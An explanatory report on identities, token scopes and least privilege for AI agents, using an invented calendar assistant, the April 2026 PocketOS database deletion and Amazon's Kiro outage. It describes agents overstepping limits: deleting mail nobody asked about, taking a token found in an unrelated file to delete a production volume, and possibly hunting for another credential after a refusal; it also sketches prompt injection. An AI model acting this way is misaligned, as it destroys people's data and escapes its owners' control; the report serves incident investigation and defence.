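# Credential scope and least privilege for AI agents: who an agent acted as, what it was allowed to do, and what to revoke afterwards

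## Agent identities, credentials and scopes, and how to test for excess

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, running commands or using other software. Much of its work happens on other systems, such as a mail server or a cloud account. These systems check an agent's request as they would anyone's, by looking up which account it comes from and what that account may do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that agents reach resources through access controls that engineers built for people and services. So when an agent deletes data, leaks a secret or enters a system it should have stayed out of, an investigator needs to establish which identity the agent acted under and what that identity could do at that moment, whether those permissions exceeded what the task needed, and which credentials the owner must now revoke (disable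 before they expire) or rotate (replace with new ones).

In this invented example, Maria connects a calendar assistant to her Google account. The consent screen asks for access to her calendars and mail, and she agrees to both. Later she reschedules a dentist appointment by phone and asks the assistant to move the calendar entry from Thursday to Friday. It moves the entry, but it also searches her mail for messages about the old appointment and permanently deletes them, including one with an attached invoice that her insurer wants to see. No attacker was involved and no server malfunctioned. The mail server carried out a valid request on Maria's account for an action she had allowed. If a log recorded only the account, it would look as if Maria had deleted the mail herself.

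### Identities, credentials and tokens

An *identity* is the account, role or service name under which a system records and authorises an action. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that holds authorisations a "principal" and described it as "the unit of accountability". If three agents and an engineer share one account, the system's *audit log* (its record of who requested which action, when, and with what result) lists all four under the same name, so the name doesn't identify which of them acted.

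A *credential* is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, a key or a token. Passwords work badly when software acts for a person, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many "allow this app to use your account" screens, describes several reasons. An outside application that holds a user's password can reach far more than it should, and the user cannot limit its access to some of the data or to a fixed period. The user can shut out that application only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it.

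OAuth replaces the password with an *access token*, a string that represents specific permissions for a set period. If Maria's assistant uses OAuth, it first asks for access to her calendars and mail. Maria logs in directly with Google, so the assistant never sees her password, and approves the request. The assistant presents proof of her approval to Google's authorisation server, which issues the token. The assistant then attaches the token to its requests, and the mail or calendar server checks the token before responding.

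Access tokens can be short-lived. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard, gives a sample that expires after 3,600 seconds. The sample comes with a *refresh token*, a second credential that the application sends only to the authorisation server to get a new access token when the old one expires. After an incident, the refresh token is often the bigger concern. The sample access token expires within the hour even if the owner does nothing, but an application that keeps a working refresh token can continue to get new access tokens.

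The *scope* of a credential is the set of actions and resources it covers. Google's scopes for Gmail range from one for seeing and editing labels to one for reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all of a user's mail. The next scope down from full access allows reading, composing and sending, but not permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Google tells developers to request the full scope only if their application needs that kind of deletion. The makers of Maria's assistant ignored this advice. If a request exceeds a token's scope, the server should refuse it with an error that Jones and Hardt call "insufficient_scope".

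Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*. Jones and Hardt define these as tokens that anyone who possesses them can use in any way that any other possessor can, without proving anything more. The server therefore cannot tell Maria's assistant from a thief who copied the token, or from a second agent that found it in a file. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond OAuth* that the server also cannot distinguish between the actions a token's scope permits, so it cannot tell a wanted action from an unwanted one. An audit log can tie a request to the identity behind the token, but the investigator still has to find out who was holding the token.

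### Where an agent's authority comes from

With *delegated access*, an agent acts with some or all of a person's permissions, as Maria's assistant does. The log may then show only the person's name. A person's permissions also usually cover much more than the agent's task, because people hold permissions for everything they do.

A *service account* is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. OAuth also lets an application present its own credentials and act on its own behalf. If an agent has its own service account, its actions are recorded under its own name, and the owner can switch it off without locking out a colleague. Both advantages are lost if several agents share the account. Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 warns that secrets shared across agents "erase accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete". The same guidance describes how an agent's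 permissions tend to grow. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the job expands from finding problems to fixing them, the agent needs write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended and moves on.

A *reachable credential* is one that nobody gave the agent for the task but that it could find and use from where it ran, such as a key in a configuration file or a token in another project's folder. A server accepts a bearer token from whoever holds it, so an agent can use a token it finds just as it would use one it was given. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS using a token it had found, which was made for managing domain names.

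In real deployments, according to Microsoft, teams consistently fail to say clearly, when asked, whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or some mix. Investigations then stall even when the logs are complete, because "the identity model was never coherent enough to make them meaningful".

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Permissions can be judged against Saltzer and Schroeder's half-century-old principle of *least privilege*, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (from a page of their survey reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Their main reason was to limit the damage that "an accident or error" can do, as with Maria's lost invoice, rather than to stop attackers. They also noted that if few programs hold a privilege, investigators have few programs to audit when someone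 misuses it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure that least privilege does not fully prevent. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

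The user had no right to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the file on the user's instruction. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which applied to a given write. His remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use it to write there, leaving the billing file untouched. Limiting the compiler's licence to the statistics file would also have protected the billing file, but a user could still have wiped the statistics file by naming it instead.

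Both ideas are harder to apply to agents, because nobody fixes an agent's steps in advance. An engineer can read a compiler's code and list the situations in which it writes a file, but an agent chooses its tools and their order while it works. Microsoft notes that no single person approves each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this makes least privilege both more important and harder to achieve, because agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as authority it holds, even if the agent never calls that tool.

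An agent is also more prone to the confused deputy problem than Hardy's compiler, which received the file name in a slot reserved for file names. An agent receives its user's request, the mail it reads and the web pages it opens all as text, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text, which is known as prompt injection. If one of the clinic's messages had asked the reader to forward Maria's last ten emails to some address, the assistant might have complied, using Maria's authority on a stranger's behalf.

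### Granted, needed and used permissions

Three sets make the question of excess precise. Let G be the *granted* permissions, meaning everything the agent's identity could do. Let N be the *needed* permissions, those the task required, and U the *used* permissions, those the agent exercised. Then:

- excess = G \ N (permissions the agent held and the task did not need)
- overreach = U \ N (permissions the agent used and the task did not need)

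Maria approved two scopes. One is the full mail scope. The other is the widest of the calendar scopes that Google publishes, which lets the holder see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar she can access. Suppose also that the assistant runs on her laptop, where another program's settings file contains a token for her online file storage. Nobody gave the assistant that token. The storage server would accept it all the same, so an investigator who wants to know what the agent could have done has to add its permissions to G. In abridged form the sets look like this:

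| Permission | G | N | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| See calendar events | yes | yes | yes |
| Change calendar events | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete calendar events | yes | no | no |
| Share or delete whole calendars | yes | no | no |
| Read mail | yes | no | yes |
| Send mail | yes | no | no |
| Permanently delete mail | yes | no | yes |
| Delete stored files | yes (reachable) | no | no |

G has eight members and N has two, so the excess has six. The overreach has two members: reading mail and permanently deleting it.

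As long as every server enforces its rules, an agent can use only the permissions it holds. U therefore lies inside G, and all overreach is also excess. Excess can exist without overreach, as with the stored files that the assistant never touched. If U contains something outside G, either the investigator has missed a credential or some server failed to enforce its rules. N \ G, the permissions the task needed but the agent lacked, is also worth checking, because the agent will be refused and may start looking for another credential.

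The permissions an identity uses are a poor guide to the ones it needs. A backup program, for example, needs permission to restore files even in a year when nothing breaks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. That figure compares permissions used with permissions granted, so some of the unused 99% may still be needed, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by rare needs alone. The same paper cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code repositories) held more privilege than they should. Neither figure is about AI agents in particular, and excess privilege was already normal before they arrived.

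### How widely to describe the task

People can usually settle G and U from records, but they will disagree about N because it depends on how broadly they describe the task. If Maria's task was "move this entry", N has two members. If it was "keep my calendar and inbox in order", reading and deleting mail both belong in N, and the same actions are no longer overreach. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of the packages of instructions and code that extend an agent's abilities, counts an action as over-privileged if it falls outside the authority that the user's request conveys or if the task can be done without it, so the same action can be legitimate under one request and over-privileged under another.

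Organisations tend to describe tasks by role, which is a very broad description. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared department-level and task-level limits on permissions, using office tasks at an invented company with six departments and weighting each permission by its risk. Compared with an agent that holds every permission, limiting the agent to what its department might ever need removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a limit for the task at hand raised the reduction to 84.4%, though this figure slightly overstates the benefit because it also counts permissions that the tasks needed and the system wrongly removed.

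For the task "transfer $100 to Bob", N is narrower still and contains only that single transfer. An OAuth scope covers a kind of action, so the bank can offer only permission to make transfers in general. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes will not solve this, because there are endless combinations of amounts and recipients, and a value like "a quarter of my balance" is not determined until the task is under way. Maria has the same problem on a smaller scale. Google offers a scope limited to events on calendars she owns, but it covers all of those events and allows creating and deleting them as well as changing them.

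Some excess comes from the scopes the provider offers, and whoever set up the agent could not have avoided it. Other excess could have been avoided by choosing a narrower scope from those the provider publishes. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs to find the smallest set of published scopes that covers the task. The safest basis for the task description is the instruction the agent had before the incident, because a description written afterwards can easily be worded to fit whatever the agent did. Where the original instruction supports two readings, the investigator can work out N for each and report both.

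### Whether the excess caused the harm

If nearly every identity holds permissions it does not need, an investigator who looks for excess will find some after almost any incident, including incidents the excess did not cause. Showing that the excess caused the harm requires a separate test of whether the same harm would have been possible with only the needed permissions (N).

Without the excess permissions, the agent could not have deleted the invoice, because being able to see and change calendar events does not let it delete mail.

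Suppose the assistant had left the mail alone but misread the request and moved a board meeting instead of the dentist appointment. G and the excess would be the same, but the harm would have required only permission to change events, which the task needed. Narrowing the mail scope would fix a real fault but wouldn't reduce the risk of moving the wrong meeting again. A confirmation step before each change would do more to prevent that.

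The test can also show that excess permission wasn't necessary for the harm, even when the agent plainly overreached. Suppose the assistant emails the notes from a private appointment to an outsider. Sending mail lies outside N, but N includes permission to change an event, which allows the assistant to add the outsider as a guest who can see the notes. Because the same disclosure was possible with N alone, least privilege, even perfectly applied, could not have ruled it out. The test is weakest in cases like this, since it shows only that the disclosure was possible, not how likely it was, and removing the mail permission might well have made it rarer.

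Published counts of agent damage seldom show how often excess permissions were to blame. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is one of the larger collections, published by Cyera, a company that sells data and AI security software. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, research, the security press and online discussion threads. They sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed the results by hand, and arrived at 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, 188 of them without an attacker. The total is uncertain, because their three categories add up to 218 without explanation and they believe that leaks and access control failures are underreported. They also sorted the cases by impact, so the count does not separate out those caused by excess permissions.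 In one case, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close a single cryptocurrency position. By the user's account, it also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, between two of the user's wallets, which on a plain reading went beyond the request. A narrower key could have prevented the transfer only if the exchange issues keys that can trade but not transfer, and Halamish and Tokarev do not say whether it does.

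## PocketOS, April 2026: a token made for domain names deletes a production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its production database, the live database containing those firms' records, with the hosting company Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that database with a single request. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. Almost everything known about what the agent did comes from him, though Railway has confirmed the request and the kind of token used. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor, which makes the agent, or Anthropic, which makes the model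 it ran on.

### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't describe further, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk on which a Railway service stores its data. It looked for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses for PocketOS's services) with Railway's command-line tool. He writes that he had no idea it could also delete data.

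The agent sent Railway's API one instruction, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of the volume that held the production database. It did not have to confirm the deletion, which took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the firms were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their data. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describes a "30-hour outage", but in Crane's post 30 hours is the length of the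 timeline.

Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. In Railway's public account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer had all their data again. He explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

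Eleven days earlier, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), had reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same instruction, and asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The thread does not mention an agent. When Crane raised the alarm, Railway's chief executive answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evals (tests of AI behaviour) for this. He may have been thinking of Railway's own agent, because his support staff had just explained the API's behaviour to a customer.

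### Whose name the deletion carried

Railway's servers received a valid token and a request to delete a volume, which the token's owner had the right to do. Abdelwahab writes that the API honoured the request as it would have honoured one from the command-line tool or from a CI pipeline, an automated job that builds and deploys software. The token belonged to a person's account, presumably Crane's, since he says he created the token, so the request appeared to the servers to come from that person.

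According to Railway's *Audit Logs*, each log entry records the event type, time, workspace, project, environment, details of the change and actor. The actor is a user, a Railway employee or Railway's own automation. There is no separate category for an agent using a user's token, and no field for the task behind a request. The log could therefore show that the owner's account deleted this volume at this time, but not that an agent was acting or that it was supposed to be working on staging.

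The documented fields don't include the token either. Entries exported through the API also have a `context` field, which might identify the token, but Railway doesn't explain what it contains. An owner with several tokens needs to know which one the agent used in order to revoke it. Railway keeps the entries for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on the Pro plan and 18 months for enterprise customers. On a 48-hour plan, the record of a Friday afternoon deletion would have expired by Sunday afternoon, a day before Crane announced the recovery.

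Neither company has published the log entry. Crane, of PocketOS, linked the deletion to the agent by publishing the command the agent ran, with the token blanked out. The command contains part of the volume's ID, so an investigator could match it to Railway's log entry and confirm that both describe the same deletion. Without the record from Cursor, the investigator would have only a user's name.

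A token for the whole workspace would have made the name even less useful. According to Railway's *Access groups*, such a token authenticates as the workspace, not as a person.

### Is every token "effectively root"?

Crane wrote that on Railway "every token is effectively root", and that the company doesn't limit tokens by operation, environment, or resource. On many computers, "root" is the administrator account that may do anything. Abdelwahab disagreed. He listed four levels of access and wrote that "the right scope existed, but the flow didn't make it obvious".

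The levels, as Railway's *Public API* still described them in December 2026, differ mainly in how much of a customer's property they reach:

| Level | What it reaches | Could it delete PocketOS's production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Yes, and it did |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if made for the workspace that held the volume |
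| Project token | One environment in one project | Not if limited to staging, unless the environments shared the volume; possibly if made for production |
| OAuth grant | Workspaces or projects the user selects, at a chosen level | Only with an administrator's level of access |

Crane is wrong about environments, because project tokens are limited to one environment. These tokens were not new. About two years earlier, in the thread *API key with restricted scope*, pascal had worked out how to use one with the API.

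He is closer to the truth about operations. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, another customer, brezzy1337, reported being able to create services through the API but not delete them. A Railway employee replied that the customer must be using an OAuth token, because only OAuth tokens go through a scope check. Personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely", the employee wrote, and could delete services because the customer was an administrator. So a personal API token could do anything its owner could do. The customer asked for tokens that could be limited to reading, to creating or to a list of permitted operations.

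Customers' reports also support Railway's admission about its token-creation flow. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao discovered that users create an account token by leaving the workspace field blank, and called this "slightly unintuitive". Account tokens are the broadest that Railway offers. Staff sometimes directed people to them too. When pascal couldn't get a project token to work and said he would rather not use an account token, an employee told him to use one anyway. The project token turned out to need a request header that was missing from the documentation.

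According to both accounts, the token in the file allowed far more than the domain work required. The accounts differ on whether Crane could have had a suitable token, and the answer depends on which job the token had to be suitable for.

### Two jobs, two measures of excess

The token's permissions can be judged against either the staging task the agent was doing or the domain management Crane made the token for. The table compares the permissions granted (G) and used (U) with those each job needed (N).

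| Permission | G | N for the staging task | N for domain management | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove custom domains | yes | no | yes | not reported |
| Change services in staging | yes | perhaps | no | not reported |
| Delete a staging volume | yes | no | no | not reported |
| Delete the production volume | yes | no | no | yes |
| Act in the owner's other workspaces | yes | no | no | not reported |

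The "perhaps" is there because Crane says little about the task except that it was routine. On a generous reading, the task was to "get staging working again", and deleting a staging volume might then belong in N, but deleting the production volume still would not. The deletion was overreach under any plausible reading of either job, which makes this case simpler than many.

The two baselines point to different faults. Measured against the staging task, the fault is that the agent could reach the token at all, since nobody gave it the token for that task. Even a narrow domain token in the same file would have been excess access, because the agent had no reason to change domains. Measured against domain management, the token had a legitimate purpose but was much too broad. If PocketOS corrected only the token's breadth, the next agent to search the folder could still take a production domain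 offline.

### Would a narrower token have prevented it?

Suppose first that the agent had only a project token limited to staging. Railway states that project tokens work only for requests to their own environment, so its servers should have refused to delete the production volume. The agent might still have deleted a staging volume. PocketOS would then have lost some test data and perhaps an afternoon, but the rental firms would have noticed nothing, so by this test the token's excess permissions caused the harm.

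The result is a little less certain because a Railway volume can apparently exist in more than one environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in a specific environment. The agent's request gave a volume ID but named no environment. If staging and production shared that ID, the result would have depended on whether Railway's servers let a staging token delete a volume that also exists in production. They should refuse the request or delete only the staging copy, but nobody has published a test of this.

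The staging token would also have had to be the only token within the agent's reach, because narrowing what an agent receives does little while a broader credential is on the same disk. The agent went looking for a credential because it had a problem it could not otherwise fix. If PocketOS had given it a staging token but left the account token in the file, the agent might have searched again after a refusal.

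Domain management is the harder case. The job needs very little. Railway's *Manage Domains with the Public API* has separate operations for checking, adding, updating and deleting a custom domain, and in the source code of Railway's command-line tool the request to add one names a single project, environment and service. A token limited to those operations could not have deleted a volume. Railway did not offer one at any of its token levels:

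- A workspace token would have been no help. Railway itself advises customers to treat one as equivalent to an administrator's access.
- A project token would have had to cover production, assuming that the domains led to the live service, and the database was in production too. Railway documents no rule that stops such a token from deleting volumes, although pascal found that project tokens could not run every query. It might not have done the job in any case. In the thread seanbnu, in *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, started, another user replied that project tokens cannot attach custom domains. That user was not an employee, so this is weak evidence.
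- An OAuth grant at member level would probably have stopped the deletion. In Railway's *Feedback* thread on roles, the company writes that members can configure services but cannot delete volumes. Such a grant would still have let the agent change a service's variables, and Crane would have had to register an application and run its login flow to manage his own domains.

Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists no OAuth scope for domains alone. Another Railway guide mentions "a few capability scopes" without naming them, so there may be a domain scope that the main documentation omits. Based on the published evidence, Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed is true for the staging task but doubtful for the domain work. Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but probably not one limited to changing domains.

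Other hosts have shown that finer limits are practical. In August 2026 Qovery (2026) released tokens that let customers set permissions for each action. It explained that a role that lets someone modify an environment often lets them delete it too, and that a person can judge whether to use that extra permission, while a token held by an agent provides no such judgment.

### The agent's written "confession"

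After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. He published the answer, which he called a confession and describes as "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume "would be scoped to staging only", without checking whether the environments shared the volume's ID or reading Railway's documentation. It also wrote that it had broken its rules by running a destructive action that nobody requested.

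The agent's explanation is a poor record because the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to an upset user, when the conversation already described the deletion. A log entry, by contrast, is created when the action happens, whether or not anyone later asks about it. A language model can write a fluent explanation of its earlier behaviour from the same material an outsider would use, and nothing in the text shows whether the explanation matches what produced the behaviour. "I guessed" might be accurate, but a reader of the transcript would suppose the same thing.

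Parts of the agent's answer can still be useful as leads. The session's record of commands and opened files would show whether the agent looked at Railway's documentation before the deletion. Railway could say whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane compared the rules the agent cited with Cursor's published prompt and his own project settings, and found them consistent. The rule that the agent quoted and claimed to have violated forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", meaning commands to the program that tracks changes in code. Deleting a volume through a hosting company's API is arguably worse, but it isn't a git command, so the rule covers it only if read broadly.

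The confession is almost useless for questions about credentials because it does not mention the token, where the agent searched, what else it found, or why it used a credential from an unrelated file. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. He gives no evidence for this beyond what Crane had already published, so it should not count as an independent account of the agent's reasoning.

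### What Railway changed

Railway's main change was to the API. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

Neither change alters the token's scope. The same account token could still order the deletion of the same volume, but the owner would have two days to cancel it. That would have been more than enough time for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway's executives within ten minutes. He could have restored the volume that afternoon, and the agent's excess permissions would have done him very little harm.

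Delayed deletion is useful because nobody has to have predicted the mistake. It protects against an agent with a perfectly scoped token that deletes the wrong thing, and against a person who does the same, as antjanlaban did. But someone has to notice within 48 hours, and the delay cannot recall a secret that an agent has read or a message it has sent. Adding the delay to the API also copies only part of the dashboard's protection. Abdelwahab writes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that before Railway schedules a deletion in the dashboard, it checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login factor if the user has set one up. The announcements about the API mention the grace period but no such check.

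Railway has been slow to update its documentation. A copy of the volume instructions from August 2026 still described deletion through the API as permanent, and in December Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

In his account of the deletion, Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's interface for agents, a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Through it an agent could log in by OAuth, receive a short-lived token and reach only the workspaces and projects that the user selected. This narrows the agent's scope and limits how long a stolen token remains useful. Railway did not introduce the interface in response to the deletion, since Crane notes that the company was promoting it the day before. By December, Railway connected agents through the user's existing command-line login by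 default, and the selection of workspaces and projects applied only to users who chose OAuth instead. The interface also refuses project tokens, Railway's narrowest kind, because Railway wants a user's identity for billing and audit trails.

The interface marks destructive tools so that agent software that supports the marks can ask the user to confirm. None of this would have affected PocketOS's agent, which took a token from a file and called the API directly. An agent that finds an account token today can still call the API this way.

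Abdelwahab promised to revisit the token creation flow and wrote that a token's scope should match its task. In December 2026, Railway's documentation listed the same three kinds of token as in April. It gave clearer advice on choosing among them but described no way to limit a token to domain changes.

### Which credentials to replace

Restoring the data did nothing about the token. The agent had read it, so a copy was probably in the session's history as well as in the original file, and it still gave access to the whole account unless someone had deleted it. The list of credentials to revoke or replace would begin there and widen with what the investigator could not rule out:

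- **The account token.** Railway states that deleting an API token takes effect immediately. Any replacement for the domain work should be as narrow as Railway allows, and should be stored where coding agents cannot read it.
- **Other credentials the agent came across.** It searched for a token, and Crane doesn't say how many files it opened on the way. Cursor's record of the session should show which ones. The staging credentials behind the original mismatch belong here too, as does any Railway login saved on the same machine.
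- **Secrets stored on Railway.** Customers keep database passwords and keys for outside services as variables there, and an account token can read them unless the customer has "sealed" them, a setting that stops anyone from reading the value back. Nobody has reported that the agent read any variables. Railway describes its audit log mostly as a record of changes, however, so the absence of an entry might not prove that it didn't.

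The last group could be by far the largest. PocketOS might reasonably have left those secrets unchanged if the session's record was complete and showed only the one request to Railway. If the record was partial, it is safer to assume that the agent may have read everything the token could reach.

Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports that anyone revoked the token or replaced any other credential. PocketOS may well have deleted the token within minutes and not thought it worth mentioning. Crane does advise Railway's customers to audit their tokens' scopes.

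If nobody revoked the token, it could have kept working for almost six months. On 21 October 2026, after an unrelated attack, Railway "invalidated every user session and token", according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The attacker had stolen a credential that Railway's build servers used. Railway had meant it only for completing builds, but an internal system accepted it more widely, and the attacker eventually obtained variables from up to 100,000 customer workspaces. Those customers had to treat the secrets in their variables as stolen, whether or not an agent had read them in April.

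## Amazon, December 2025: an agent acting under an engineer's role

In the Amazon incident, four months before the one at PocketOS, the agent apparently had the permissions of the engineer who ran it, so it didn't need to look for a token. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it.

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer went down in one of the two mainland China regions run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Customers use Cost Explorer to see what they are spending on AWS, and a region is a group of data centres in one area. The Financial Times reported the interruption on 20 February 2026. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it. The public evidence is therefore mostly the Financial Times's anonymous sources and Amazon's replies to them.

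### Two accounts of the interruption

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times report. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which the company normally required. Employees also described a recent incident involving another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

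Amazon published a reply the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. It wrote that the problem came from a misconfigured role and could equally have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon said the event affected a single service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (access to the live systems that customers use). It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

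Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that this made the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The company said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action.

Both accounts say that Kiro was involved, and Amazon says that the permissions were broader than intended. In its published reply, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but does not dispute the 13 hours or the deletion. The accounts conflict over the cause and the second incident. Amazon's own statements about the second incident don't quite match. It first said that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something did happen, and later denied that any second event had affected AWS at all. Both statements could be true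 if the trouble was in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

### What an agent inherits with a role

A role in AWS is an identity that a person or program takes on for a limited time, using temporary credentials that AWS issues. The tools that an engineer starts can usually send requests with the engineer's credentials. If one of those tools is an agent, AWS checks its requests against the engineer's role and logs them under the engineer's session. The agent's granted permissions (G) are therefore the same as the engineer's.

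Amazon's explanation covers only part of the resulting excess. Let E be the permissions the engineer was meant to have. If the task needed nothing beyond E, the agent's excess has two parts:

- G \ E (permissions the role held by mistake)
- E \ N (permissions the engineer's job required but this task did not)

Correcting the role would have removed the permissions that the engineer's job didn't require (G \ E). Kiro would still have held the many permissions that the job required but the repair didn't (E \ N).

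Approval rules can fail in the same way. Suppose a company requires a second approver for ordinary changes but lets certain engineers skip that step in an emergency. An agent running under one of their roles can skip it too, even though the exception was meant for people. The reason no second approval was needed in December isn't in the published accounts.

Kiro's own request for authorisation would not have added a second person's approval, because it goes to the engineer running the agent. Users can also configure which actions Kiro may take. Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked before the deletion or what the engineer agreed to.

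### Login, service account or delegation

An invented example makes the alternatives easier to compare. An engineer named Ravi asks a repair agent to correct a currency setting in a live billing service. Ravi has permission to read logs, change settings and delete environments, but the task needs only the first two.

Ravi signs in and starts the agent, which sends its requests with his credentials. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this kind of arrangement "impersonation". Within the rights the token covers, the agent is indistinguishable from Ravi. It could delete the environment, and the log would name him. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents which reuse a person's token destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable.

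**The agent has its own service account.** Ravi's team creates an account called repair-agent and lets it read logs, change settings and restart services, which it needs for other repairs. The log now shows the agent's name, and the server refuses a deletion. But the log may not show who asked for the work. As in Hardy's confused deputy, a colleague who isn't allowed to restart services could ask the agent to do it, and the server would accept the request because the agent has permission.

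A service account also tends to collect permissions for every job the agent does. On its security blog, AWS explains that an agent on AgentCore, its hosting service, runs under one role whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. The runtime's settings cannot narrow that role for a single job, so the agent has to request separate, narrower credentials. Still, giving an agent its own role is better than letting it use an engineer's. In the stages of maturity that AWS's documentation describes for managing agents, an early stage gives each agent a dedicated role and logs its activity separately from people's. At a later stage, company-wide policies help prevent agents from taking on human roles, the arrangement that the Financial Times described.

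**The agent has delegated access that records both names.** Under *RFC 8693* this works as follows:

1. Ravi signs in and receives a token that names him.
2. The agent obtains a token that names it.
3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server, with Ravi's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and asks for a particular scope.
4. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Ravi. His token can include a "may_act" entry that names the agents allowed to do so.
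5. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the billing service.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://billing.example.com",
  "exp": 1765793400,
  "sub": "ravi@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent" },
  "scope": "logs:read settings:write"
}
```

Each line is a *claim*, a statement that the authorisation server makes about the token. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies Ravi, the person the agent is working for, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent. The other claims give the token's issuer, intended service, expiry time and scope. If the billing service logs both names, an investigator can see that the agent made the change on Ravi's behalf.

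The actor token is optional. If the agent sends only Ravi's token, the server can issue a new token that names only Ravi, which is impersonation again. A system that uses token exchange therefore may not record the agent, so an investigator has to check for the "act" claim.

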